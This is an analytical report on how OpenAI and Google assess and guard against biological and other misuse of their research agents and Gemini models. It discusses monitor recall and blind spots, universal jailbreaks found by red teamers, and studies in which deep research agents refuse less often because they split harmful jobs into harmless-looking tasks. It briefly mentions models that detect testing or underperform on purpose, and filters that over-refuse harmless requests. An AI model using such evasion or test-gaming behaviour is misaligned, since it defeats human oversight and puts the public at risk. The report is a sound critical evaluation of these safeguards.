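Two filters then check the conversation as it happens. A small, fast classifier detects text about biology. A second AI model, the reasoning monitor, then classifies that text by category and determines whether the user may see it. The filters cover all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. Checking the tool calls matters for a browsing product because it may collect a lot of material before it writes anything.

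OpenAI backs up the filters with account bans. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, look for people trying to misuse the agent. OpenAI bans them, tries to stop them from returning under another account, and may report extreme cases to the police. Teran wrote that OpenAI had concentrated on spotting prolonged misuse instead of blocking every dangerous question, but the card describes blocking as the main safeguard and bans as the backup.

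Restrictions this broad also hinder legitimate research. OpenAI was therefore building a programme that would give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers to yellow questions but still block red ones.

### How well each layer scored

OpenAI tested the training without the filters. On difficult prompts written by experienced red teamers with relevant PhDs, the agent responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini. A safe response could be a refusal or a suitably vague answer. On a second set of risky prompts, which resembled real traffic, the agent scored 96.9% and o4-mini scored 90.5%.

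On the experts' prompts, about 22% of o4-mini's responses were unsafe, compared with about 12% of the agent's. Ordinary users would see far fewer unsafe responses, because OpenAI chose these prompts for their difficulty. But o4-mini is an odd comparison, because the agent is most closely related to o3. A score for o3 would have better shown what the new training achieved.

The filters have two scores each:

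| Filter | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology, among all subjects | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content, among biology conversations | 0.838 | 0.647 |

Recall is the share of dangerous answers that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are actually dangerous. If a batch of answers includes 100 dangerous ones, a recall of 0.838 means the monitor catches about 84 and misses 16. With a precision of 0.647, those 84 are only about 65% of the answers it flags, so it flags about 130 in total, including 46 harmless ones.

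OpenAI favoured recall, accepting that the filters would sometimes block safe uses. A false alarm from the classifier only gives the monitor more text to check, but one from the monitor can block an answer to an honest biologist. It is hard to tell from these figures how often that happens. Dangerous requests are much rarer in real traffic than in the test, which lowers precision, but most harmless requests are easier to recognise than the borderline cases OpenAI picked.

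### Why the two recalls can't be multiplied

Dangerous content has to get past both filters, so it is tempting to multiply 0.960 by 0.838 and conclude that together they catch about 80% of it. The correct calculation for a single check is:

P(caught) = P(classifier flags it | dangerous) × P(monitor flags it | dangerous, and classifier flagged it)

OpenAI published neither of the numbers on the right. The classifier's 0.960 is its recall for all biology, in a sample that resembles ordinary traffic. Its recall for dangerous biology could be higher, because detailed laboratory advice is easy to recognise as biology, or lower, if attackers adapt to it. The monitor's 0.838 comes from a deliberately hard set that included attacks that had got past an earlier version. It would probably do better on a typical dangerous request. The filters also check each exchange at several points, so they may have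 more than one chance to catch dangerous content.

Multiplying the failure rates of the training and the monitor is just as risky, because the trained agent and the monitor are both AI models and may share blind spots. If 12% of attempts beat the training and 16% beat the monitor, about 2% would get through if the failures were independent, but 12% would get through if every attempt that beat the training also beat the monitor.

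Somebody who keeps trying can get past safeguards that rarely fail. If 2% of attempts succeeded, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 64% of the time. But one answer isn't enough to make a weapon, so the greater danger is a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on many different questions. OpenAI made preventing universal jailbreaks the core of its work.

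Bans are supposed to deter repeated attempts, because an attacker who fails dozens of times leaves dozens of warnings. OpenAI tested this by sending two days of red teamers' traffic through its enforcement system. Every tester active on those days was flagged for human review, and staff banned them all. This is a good result against people who attack all day, but an attacker who spreads requests over months and several accounts would be harder to catch, and OpenAI reports no test of that.

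### What outside testers found

Sixteen red teamers with relevant PhDs tried to get dangerous biological help from a pre-launch version of the agent that had its safety training and early filters. They sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which they considered 110 unsafe and 69 safe but worth reviewing. In 25 of the 69, the agent had refused too much. Sixteen of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

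Sixteen out of 179 is about 9%, but this isn't the attack success rate, because the testers chose what to submit and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts they made. OpenAI also doesn't publish the threshold or say how many of the 16 cases it fixed and how many it decided to allow.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. Testing began on o3 with an older set of safeguards, and all seven attacks later worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched them and planned to send the institute the updated system for more testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had early access for testing, but the system card doesn't report its results.

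The seven attacks are less worrying because UK AISI had advantages that real attackers lack. It could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) adds that the company had switched off account bans for the tests. By September, the institute had made more than a dozen detailed reports on the safeguards of the agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Late in the process, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real user banned. But the institute could apparently still find such attacks, so the case for safety at that point depended partly on the bans.

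FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses, each of which let attacks past some layers of the safeguards but not all. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way, though the card doesn't name those models. FAR.AI also warned that the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could be a single point of failure, in which case the safeguards would offer less protection than the number of layers suggests.

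OpenAI kept looking for weaknesses in its safeguards after launch. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that could get answers to all ten of its test questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a later version of the scheme into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. A bounty gives skilled people a reason to report a weakness instead of using or selling it. But participants in the 2025 scheme had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering all their findings, so the scheme did little to inform the public.

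Most of what outsiders know about these tests comes from OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out the terms for testers of GPT-5, which came out three weeks after the agent. Testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before the release. They could check the card's summary of their work for accuracy, but OpenAI had the final say on what went into it. Once the model was public, they could publish independent tests of it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) called external reviews across the industry "far from independent". I wouldn't dismiss the findings, since OpenAI did publish unflattering ones, but readers can't tell what it left out.

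### The risks OpenAI accepted

The card lists five remaining risks and explains why OpenAI considered each one small enough:

| Remaining risk | OpenAI's reason for accepting it |
|---|---|
| Someone finds a new universal jailbreak after launch | They are hard to find, people who try may get banned, and OpenAI expects to fix publicly discovered ones |
| Experts disagree about what is dangerous, so the policy lets some of it through | The policy is cautious, and refusing too much is the likelier mistake |
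| A user collects dangerous information bit by bit | Novices gained no significant uplift in the quiz experiment |
| Forbidden information appears briefly while the agent works, before the filters block the answer | It is unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm |
| A customer with vetted access misuses it or fails to protect it | Conditions and vetting are strict |

The reply on new jailbreaks is the most important and has the most testing behind it. Its weak point is the word "publicly", because a serious attacker who finds a jailbreak will keep quiet about it. OpenAI would then have to spot it in the traffic, where a jailbreak that fools the monitor is the most likely to be missed. The reason for accepting the third risk is much weaker, since the quizzes were too short to test it. The vetted access programme didn't exist yet, so nobody could know how well the vetting would work.

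### Secrecy and security

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group read an internal report and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. The card contains only a public summary of that report, so outsiders have to judge the conclusion without all the evidence. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that its safeguards were robust, but not a complete argument that the product was safe. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* strongly approved of the precautions but found it hard to verify how effective or "real" such efforts were. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted a blunter comment from the publication Transformer that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

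OpenAI says the internal report includes information that could help attackers. In June, it gave a similar reason for withholding some details of its planned safeguards, saying they could help people get around them. This is a good reason to keep the successful attacks and the monitor's instructions secret, but a poor one for withholding how many attempts the red teamers made or how many of their 16 serious cases led to a fix. Those numbers would help readers judge the safeguards and would be of little use to an attacker.

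The objection about security is more serious. The filters and bans run on OpenAI's own systems, so anyone who stole the model could run it without them and train away its refusals. The card's security section lists general measures, such as access controls, monitoring and specialist staff, in much the same words as the June post. Stein-Perlman found nothing substantive in what OpenAI had said about security, not even which kinds of attacker it thought it could stop. He guessed that OpenAI was slightly above level 2 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. He considered level 3 appropriate because criminals might steal a model and publish it.

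His guess isn't evidence that OpenAI's security was poor, but OpenAI has published little that could prove him wrong. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework's security standard for High models consists mostly of principles, such as multi-factor authentication, so it is hard to evaluate. OpenAI's general case for secrecy covers the details of its defences, but the company could still name the kinds of thief it expects to keep out, as Anthropic had already done, without explaining how.

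## Violence, risky advice and personal data

Most people who misuse a research product will probably want something far less deadly than a biological weapon, such as help planning an assault or a former partner's address. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no level for these harms because they fall well short of the thousands of deaths in its definition of severe harm. OpenAI covers them in its content policies and reports what share of a model's responses complied with those policies, but it doesn't say what share would be good enough for release.

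OpenAI wrote in the deep research card that web research might lead the model to give guidance useful for violence, with "a level of detail that our models would not otherwise provide". In the one example it gave, an outside red teamer used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group known for promoting and facilitating violence.

A journalist who covers extremism could have a good reason to make the same request. The channels could presumably be found without the product, so it mainly saved the tester some work. In response, OpenAI revised some of its policies, trained the model further to refuse forbidden requests, and monitored for abuse. It doesn't report whether the released version would still find the channels.

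### Refusal scores for deep research

The scores below are the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's content policies, so 1 is perfect. The card also reports tests of malicious instructions hidden in web pages, a separate risk in which the user is usually the victim.

| Test | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o1 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forbidden requests | 0.98 | — | 0.99 | 0.97 |
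| Harder forbidden requests | 0.80 | 0.91 | — | 0.89 |
| Known jailbreaks | 0.89 | — | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Conversations that had beaten o3-mini | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Risky advice, marked automatically | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Deep research scored 1 to 12 points below o1 in all four tests that included both. It did better than GPT-4o in four out of five tests. It was also the least likely of the three to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as translating a sentence about bombs.

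The scores in the last two rows are low because OpenAI built both tests from conversations in which testers tried to make models misbehave.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the models could browse during any of the tests in the table. It ran its hacking tests and several of its biology tests both with and without browsing, but reports no such comparison for these. The scores therefore can't show whether web research makes the model's answers more dangerous, which was the risk OpenAI described.

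### Ranking risky advice

OpenAI asked red teamers to create conversations in which models behaved unsafely, with a focus on risky advice such as help with planning attacks. The red teamers ranked the responses of several models by safety. OpenAI says every model in this exercise could browse. The red teamers judged deep research safer than GPT-4o in 59.2% of pairs and safer than o3-mini in 45.4% (each ±3.9 points). They judged o3-mini safer than GPT-4o in 63.5%.

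A pairwise ranking is useful because people often find it easier to agree on which of two answers is worse than on a score for each. It can also be checked for consistency. Deep research beat GPT-4o with odds of 59.2 to 40.8, or 1.45, and o3-mini beat deep research with odds of 54.6 to 45.4, or 1.20. If all three models sit on a single scale of safety, multiplying the odds should predict how o3-mini does against GPT-4o:

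1.45 × 1.20 ≈ 1.745, and 1.745 / 2.745 ≈ 63.6%

This is almost exactly the reported figure. The match is closer than expected given the margins, so OpenAI may have calculated the percentages from such a statistical model instead of counting wins directly. Either way, the order is o3-mini, then deep research, then GPT-4o, though o3-mini's lead over deep research only just exceeds the margin.

The ranking doesn't measure how safe a model is in absolute terms, because one response wins even when both are harmless or both are dangerous. It also ignores how much worse the losing response is, so a model that is slightly vaguer than its rival in six of ten conversations and gives a usable attack plan in the other four would still win 60% of the time. The ranking compares deep research only with other models that could browse, so it doesn't measure how much risk web access adds.

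OpenAI also turned these conversations into the automatic test in the last row of the table, where deep research scored 0.67 and o3-mini 0.61, the reverse of the red teamers' ranking. The automatic test only records whether a response is unsafe, while the red teamers may also have considered how harmful it was. Deep research might have given unsafe answers less often than o3-mini but in more detail, which would explain both results and fit OpenAI's original worry. Chance or different browsing settings could also explain the results.

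### ChatGPT agent compared with o3

On OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests, ChatGPT agent scored a perfect 1.000 in every category except two that concern personal data, where it got 0.996 and 0.988. OpenAI called this set "relatively saturated" and planned to stop publishing it. Its replacement is a harder set of long conversations that resemble those of real users. These are some of the results:

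| Category | ChatGPT agent | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.989 | 0.920 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.933 | 0.838 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.826 | 0.739 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.803 | 0.672 |
| Personal data | 0.932 | 0.925 |

The share of unsafe responses fell from 16.2% to 6.7% in conversations about violent wrongdoing, and from 8.0% to 1.1% in conversations about extremism. These are large improvements, although OpenAI doesn't report how many conversations each category contains. The agent still responded unsafely in about a fifth of conversations about threatening harassment, and its score on personal data barely changed.

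ChatGPT agent can always browse. OpenAI says that o3 could browse in the tests of factual accuracy, but does not say whether it could in these tests. If o3 had no web access, the comparison combines the effects of new training and new tools. OpenAI also does not report how often the agent searched during these conversations. If it mostly answered without searching, the scores are weak evidence of the dangers of a browsing product. As a further safeguard, OpenAI blocks the agent from certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity.

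### How harmless facts become revealing

Many facts about a private person are online, such as an old address, a hobby or a relative's name. OpenAI warned that such facts may reveal little individually but can give "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life when combined. Researchers call this the mosaic effect.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's classic estimate that postcode, gender and date of birth together are enough to single out about 87% of Americans, although each fact alone fits many people. An 80-year lifespan contains about 29,000 possible birth dates, which gives about 58,000 combinations of birth date and gender. If a postcode has 10,000 residents spread evenly across those combinations, the chance that nobody else shares a given resident's combination is about e^(−10,000/58,000), or 84%.

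Deep research makes it faster to combine facts about a person. On PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people, it answered 86% of questions correctly, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1. OpenAI rightly presents this as progress against made-up answers, but it also means that someone assembling a file on another person can rely on more of what the product finds.

OpenAI has long trained its models to withhold private information such as home addresses, even when that information is available online. For deep research it updated its rules, added training data and introduced a blocklist, though it doesn't say what is on the list. It tested compliance with 55 examples written by people and 200 generated by a model. Deep research scored 0.96 and 0.98, while a version that OpenAI calls "rails free", presumably one without these protections, scored 0.69 and 0.78. If each example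 is a pass or a fail, deep research failed about 6 of the 255 and the "rails free" version about 61. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model could browse during the tests.

OpenAI decided that ChatGPT agent should not do online research to find or infer data that people strongly expect to be private. The agent correctly refused privacy-invading tasks 98.5% of the time. In all ten manual tests, it also refused to make decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or credit based on highly sensitive data. Ten tests is a very small sample, since a model that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all ten in about one attempt out of 18.

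Refusal tests suit obviously invasive requests, but the mosaic effect, in which scattered details combine to reveal private information, is harder to catch because each search can look harmless. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents sometimes identified anonymous people during ordinary tasks without being asked.

### Independent tests of profiling

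*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) names ChatGPT's deep research as a tool that makes it easier to compile personal data. It found that only 0.2% of the published work it reviewed dealt with this risk.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked commercial products to profile 30 consenting computer scientists from their names and employers. Gemini's deep research mode refused every time, while the deep research modes of Doubao, Qwen, Meta AI and Perplexity never refused. The study did not include OpenAI's deep research.

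The products that complied weren't very good at finding personal information. Perplexity found about five facts per person, and 54% were correct. Meta AI found 18, and fewer than 1% were correct. Human investigators found about 15 facts in 18 minutes, all correct. But an agent the researchers built on Gemini 2.5 Pro found 96 facts per person with 93% accuracy, and it refused only 3% of the time.

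The same Gemini model refused everything inside Google's deep research product and almost nothing inside the researchers' own agent. It also refused 70% of requests without web access and none with search and reasoning switched on. A refusal rate measured in one product evidently can't be assumed to hold for another that runs on the same model. The 30 scientists were unusually easy targets because academics publish so much about themselves. A profile of an average person would probably be less detailed.

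Other studies have tried to identify the people behind anonymous texts. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific published work. Wen and Li later searched all 1,250 interviews in the same collection and could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%). The earlier study had focused on scientists who described particular projects, and they are easier to trace than most people.

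Wen and Li then created 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The best models named the right person in almost half of them. Web search helped every model that they tested both with and without it. Instructions to respect privacy cut the success rate on a sample of the interviews from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching. A test that checks only the final answer would count those responses as safe, even though the search records would contain the name.

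### Independent tests of harmful requests

OpenAI was concerned that the web would supply dangerous detail. Several academic studies suggest that research tools can also make a model less likely to refuse.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, put plainly harmful questions to seven open models, first alone and then as part of open-source deep research systems. The models failed to refuse 2% to 19% of the time alone and 49% to 89% of the time in the research systems. The researchers counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, which probably exaggerates the effect. When another AI model judged the responses instead, the failure rate still rose for all seven models, by 9 to 62 percentage points.

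The researchers' explanation resembles the mosaic effect. A deep research system splits a job into small tasks, and each task looks harmless to the model that carries it out. The harm becomes obvious only when the system writes its report, and by then the model tends to finish the job. The researchers also found signs in the model's internal activity that it recognised the material as harmful at that stage but still didn't refuse.

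*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models refused less often on all four of its question sets when they could retrieve information. Adding safety instructions only partly reversed this drop.

The content of web pages may affect the harmfulness of a model's answers less than expected. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight small and medium-sized models web pages related to a harmful request. Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised the harmfulness of the answers by an average of 25% compared with no page. The researchers concluded that the harmful material came from the model's own knowledge. If so, blocking dangerous websites would leave much of the problem unsolved.

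It's uncertain how far these results apply to OpenAI's products, because the models tested were mostly small and open, and OpenAI trained deep research on safety examples written for browsing. Training clearly makes a difference. In *SafeArena* (2025), a test of web-browsing agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58% of harmful tasks, while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused. The most direct check would be to give OpenAI's products the same harmful requests with browsing on and off, and score both the material they collect and the answers they write. Neither of OpenAI's cards includes this comparison.

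## Google's findings for Gemini

Google's published findings on biological risk concern the Gemini models that power its products. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's list of frontier safety reports had one entry, for Gemini 3 Pro, and none for Google's Deep Research product or a browsing agent. Google has since published reports on two more models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon.

A customer who wants to know what Google found about Deep Research therefore has to work out which model it uses, and Google has changed the model at least once. When Haas and Basu Mallick announced the rebuilt agent in December 2025, it ran on Gemini 3 Pro. By April 2026, Google's *Deep Research 预览版*, the Chinese edition of a developer page, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the agent's identifier still ended in "12-2025". Google also added Deep Research Max, which, according to The Decoder, spends extra computing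 time on reasoning, searching and revising its report. The model cards for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't mention Deep Research.

This arrangement would be fine if Google tested its models with the tools its products add, as it promises in its framework to try to do. But a product can do things its model can't do alone. It can also refuse different requests, as Chen and colleagues found when they compared Google's deep research mode with their own agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

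The original Deep Research also ran on versions of Gemini that Google had trained for repeated web searches, according to *Building Gemini Deep Research*, a summary by the software vendor ZenML. Tests of the standard models would not have measured any effects of that training.

Google published safety information on Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates a browser. AI Agent Index's *Gemini*, an outside profile of Google's assistant, cites this information for two safeguards: Google trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions, and Google monitors and filters what the model does while it runs. For the results of biological tests, the profile cites the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. The Decoder reported that in July 2026 Google built computer use into its general model as a tool for developers.

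### The Deep Think alert

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, at first without a model card, as Fortune (2025) reported. In the card it later published, Google placed the model below its Critical Capability Level (CCL) for CBRN weapons. According to the AI Agent Index, Google found that the model produced detailed technical knowledge, but no Gemini model consistently or completely helped a user through the key bottlenecks.

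Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, in August 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached the early warning alert threshold for the critical capability level on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Google could not yet tell whether the model had reached the level itself.

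The card describes several kinds of test, starting with multiple-choice questions from three outside sources, including SecureBio's virology questions and WMDP. Google shuffled the answer options over 100 runs so that a model couldn't gain by favouring one position. Deep Think scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on all the question sets. Google treats a low score as reassuring and a high score as inconclusive, because the questions test knowledge that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm.

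Specialists then graded the model's written answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects for accuracy, completeness and practical usefulness. Google left chemistry to outside testers. Deep Think often gave more detail than its predecessors, but it still didn't consistently get a user past all the bottlenecks.

The alert was based mainly on the third exercise, in which eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific attack scenarios. Google asked them how much the model would increase a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They estimated "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches.

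Google doesn't publish the estimates, and it says the experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model. Experts who agree on how much the model helps an attacker could therefore still disagree about how much danger it adds. For example, a model that doubles the chance of success adds one percentage point if the chance was 1%, but only a hundredth of a point if it was 0.01%.

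Google also hired specialist groups, which it doesn't name, to test the model with their own methods. In interim results, the groups reported that Deep Think planned better than earlier models and sometimes gave technical help that a person could act on, but also made errors that only an expert would notice. OpenAI's experts had said much the same about ChatGPT agent two weeks earlier.

Google released Deep Think with extra safeguards, "based on an internal safety case", a structured argument that the safeguards made the risk acceptable. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch. Google hasn't published the safety case, and it withheld its threat models to avoid helping attackers.

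### Gemini 3 Pro and the change of yardstick

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) states in one sentence that Google's later analysis of Deep Think "confirmed that the CCL was not met". The report doesn't describe that analysis, so outsiders don't know why Google changed its assessment.

Gemini 3 Pro reached neither the CCL nor the alert threshold, even though its published scores were higher than Deep Think's on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology, and about the same on SecureBio's virology test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that safety tests in Deep Think mode gave consistent results, so testing a weaker mode doesn't explain why the model stayed below the alert threshold.

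The rating is lower partly because Google changed its framework between the two models. Google previously assessed mainly what the model could do. It now assesses how much additional harm to expect in the real world, which it considers a better measure. Expected harm is closer to what matters, but it depends on estimates that Google itself calls "highly uncertain". Google doesn't say how Gemini 3 Pro would have rated under the old threshold, or Deep Think under the new one. Without at least one of those results, nobody outside Google can tell how much of the drop came from the change in framework rather than the model.

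| Model | Date | CBRN alert threshold | CBRN CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Reached | Undecided at launch, later ruled out |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Not reached, under the new framework | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Reached | Ruled out "with reasonable confidence" |
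| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | No new assessment | Judged unlikely |

The Gemini 3 Pro report describes its method in much more detail than the earlier cards. For the red-teaming, experts divided each scenario into stages and wrote a short summary of what someone could find using only the internet. They then tried to get the model to provide more than that. They found minimal uplift in all four domains. In biology, chemistry and radiological weapons, the model mostly saved time by summarising public information. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable but contained little that wasn't already online.

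Google's unnamed outside testers found that the model might save time for technically trained people, but that it was of minimal use to people with less training and sometimes made things worse for them. They rated its potential for misuse in the radiological and nuclear domains "moderate", the second of four levels.

Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, apparently the one Hong and colleagues later published. Google rightly notes that the trial used an older Gemini model, so it provides little evidence about what Gemini 3 Pro might add.

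Google did not name the testers, which weakens this evidence. On the blog thezvi, a reader of a post about the Gemini 3 report found it "disappointing how little we know about external testing". The reader argued that known institutions could at least confirm Google's basic account on the day of release, even if their own reports took longer. This request seems modest, since OpenAI had named SecureBio, FAR.AI and two government institutes in July.

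### Whether the models could search during the biological tests

Google gave Gemini 3 Pro a custom web search tool for its hacking tests. Neither the Deep Think card nor the Gemini 3 Pro report mentions such a tool for the biological tests. In describing those tests, they mention the web only as the baseline the model has to beat.

Google found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers "consistently lacked the detail" that an attacker with low to medium resources would need. This was Google's main reason for reassurance, but if the model couldn't search during the test, it may not apply to Deep Research, which can search for the missing detail. Deep Research might not find it, because some practical knowledge is never written down, but a test without search can't show how often it would. SecureBio's work on ChatGPT agent suggests that search could make a real difference, since that agent's clearest gain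 over o3 was on questions whose answers were in obscure papers.

If the experts used a version that could search, the findings cover more of what Deep Research does, but they still might not cover tasks in which it reads hundreds of sources. Google could remove most of this uncertainty by stating which tools the model had, and the rest by repeating one of its scenarios with Deep Research.

Google compares the model's answers with what is already on the web and counts a lack of new information in the model's favour. A deep research product will usually look harmless by this standard, however useful its report is. Google also judged that saving time wasn't enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

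That judgment is reasonable if laboratory work takes up most of an attacker's time, but weaker if research does. Suppose an attacker has time for two attempts, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. If faster research allows four attempts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, even though the attacker has learned nothing new. Google's own threshold is about expected harm, so its assessment should count the additional harm an attacker could do with the time saved.

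### The alert returns

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is the most relevant document for the version of Deep Research that runs on that model. It reports its biological finding in one row of a table. Google tested the model in Deep Think mode and found that it could provide "highly accurate and actionable information", whereas Gemini 3 Pro's information had been "accurate and occasionally actionable". The model still did not provide novel or sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages, and it stayed below the alert threshold. The card gives no biological scores and refers readers to the previous model's report for more detail.

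Google relies on what it calls a safety buffer. If a model is below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL. This also lets it skip tests on weaker models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* uses the results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was less capable. The buffer works only if the threshold is far enough below the CCL, and Google publishes neither the threshold nor the distance between them.

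In August 2026, a model from the cheaper Flash line triggered the alert again. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that some expert red teamers obtained accurate and actionable information "across the full harm journey" in both scenarios they tested. This result is more serious than any Google had reported for Deep Think, which it said provided uplift only in some stages.

Google nevertheless concluded that the model had not reached the CCL. It pointed out that the average red-teaming score and the uplift over the web were both modest, and that experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details. The need for steering is a good reason to think most beginners would fail. But Google's CCL also covers trained biologists with little money, who might be able to steer the model. A few experts also succeeded, which the average score does not show.

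Google also ruled out the lower Tracked Capability Level, which covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm, saying the model lacked the expert knowledge and practical depth to complete "priority harm journeys". This appears to conflict with the finding that experts got usable information across two full journeys. The two levels may use different scenarios, which would explain the discrepancy, but Google doesn't say so in the card.

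A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reused these results. Google had found no meaningful new capability in the relevant domains and was confident that the new model was also unlikely to reach either level. Under Google's 2026 framework, a later version needs a full new assessment only if its capabilities have increased materially and the increase could undermine the case for accepting the risk. This rule is sensible for small updates, but 3.8 Flash started from a model that had already triggered the alert, so it had less buffer left.

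Google's disclosure became far longer with Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026. Google first gave access only to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about ten pages to CBRN risks and assesses both capability levels separately. It also has a section on whether the model deliberately underperformed or detected that it was being tested.

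In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi strongly approves of publishing a 217-page report but finds it frustrating because it often gives scores without any way to interpret them. The blogger also accuses Google of switching between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always wins, and notes that the frontier safety summary "cannot rule out various thresholds" and that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models. Low scores are less reassuring if a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested.

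### Google's safeguards

For Deep Think, Google combined training, filters and usage limits. Automated systems also reviewed usage afterwards and flagged possible misuse for human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, who could have an account disabled. Because this review didn't have to happen in real time, Google could use slower and more powerful methods. It expected an attacker to need many exchanges over a long period, which would give reviewers several chances to notice the misuse.

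Google DeepMind later explained that an answer breaks its rules if it gives concrete help with an attack, but not if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. This is simpler than OpenAI's three categories and does not specify how Google treats detailed laboratory advice useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers.

Google reports that internal and external red teams kept attacking these safeguards, but not how often the attacks succeeded. OpenAI's July card gave the recall of its filters and disclosed seven universal attacks. Google's cards for Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro contain nothing comparable, so readers can't judge from them how well the safeguards work. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists two main risks: jailbreaks, which Google calls "an open research problem", and the possibility that the model may get worse over long conversations.

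Google was more specific than OpenAI about protection against theft. It said Deep Think's protection was in line with level 2 of RAND's five-level scale, the level Google's framework then required for the CBRN threshold. Google's 2026 framework recommends "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

Google also publishes automated scores for ordinary harmful content, such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. It reports only how much each model changed from an earlier one. A minus sign means fewer violations:

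| Model | Compared with | Text in English | Other languages | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Deep Think | 2.5 Pro | −16.3 | −1.0 | +2.1 |
| 3 Pro | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 |
| 3.1 Pro | 3 Pro | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 |

The changes are apparently in percentage points, which are hard to interpret without a starting level. A fall of 10.4 points could mean that violations went from 11% to under 1%, or from 40% to about 30%. Readers also can't add up the changes over several models, because Google revises the tests between model cards. A single score covers everything from medical misinformation to incitement, so readers can't tell from it whether the 5.4-point rise in other languages involved anything dangerous. Google says its reviewers checked the flagged answers and found that they were overwhelmingly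 false alarms or not egregious. Deep Think's improvement had a drawback, since the model sometimes refused harmless requests.

### Google's alert and OpenAI's label

Google's alert for Deep Think came 15 days after OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High. Both companies had evidence of some uplift but couldn't say whether it was enough. Each released its product with extra safeguards, and neither published its argument that these were adequate.

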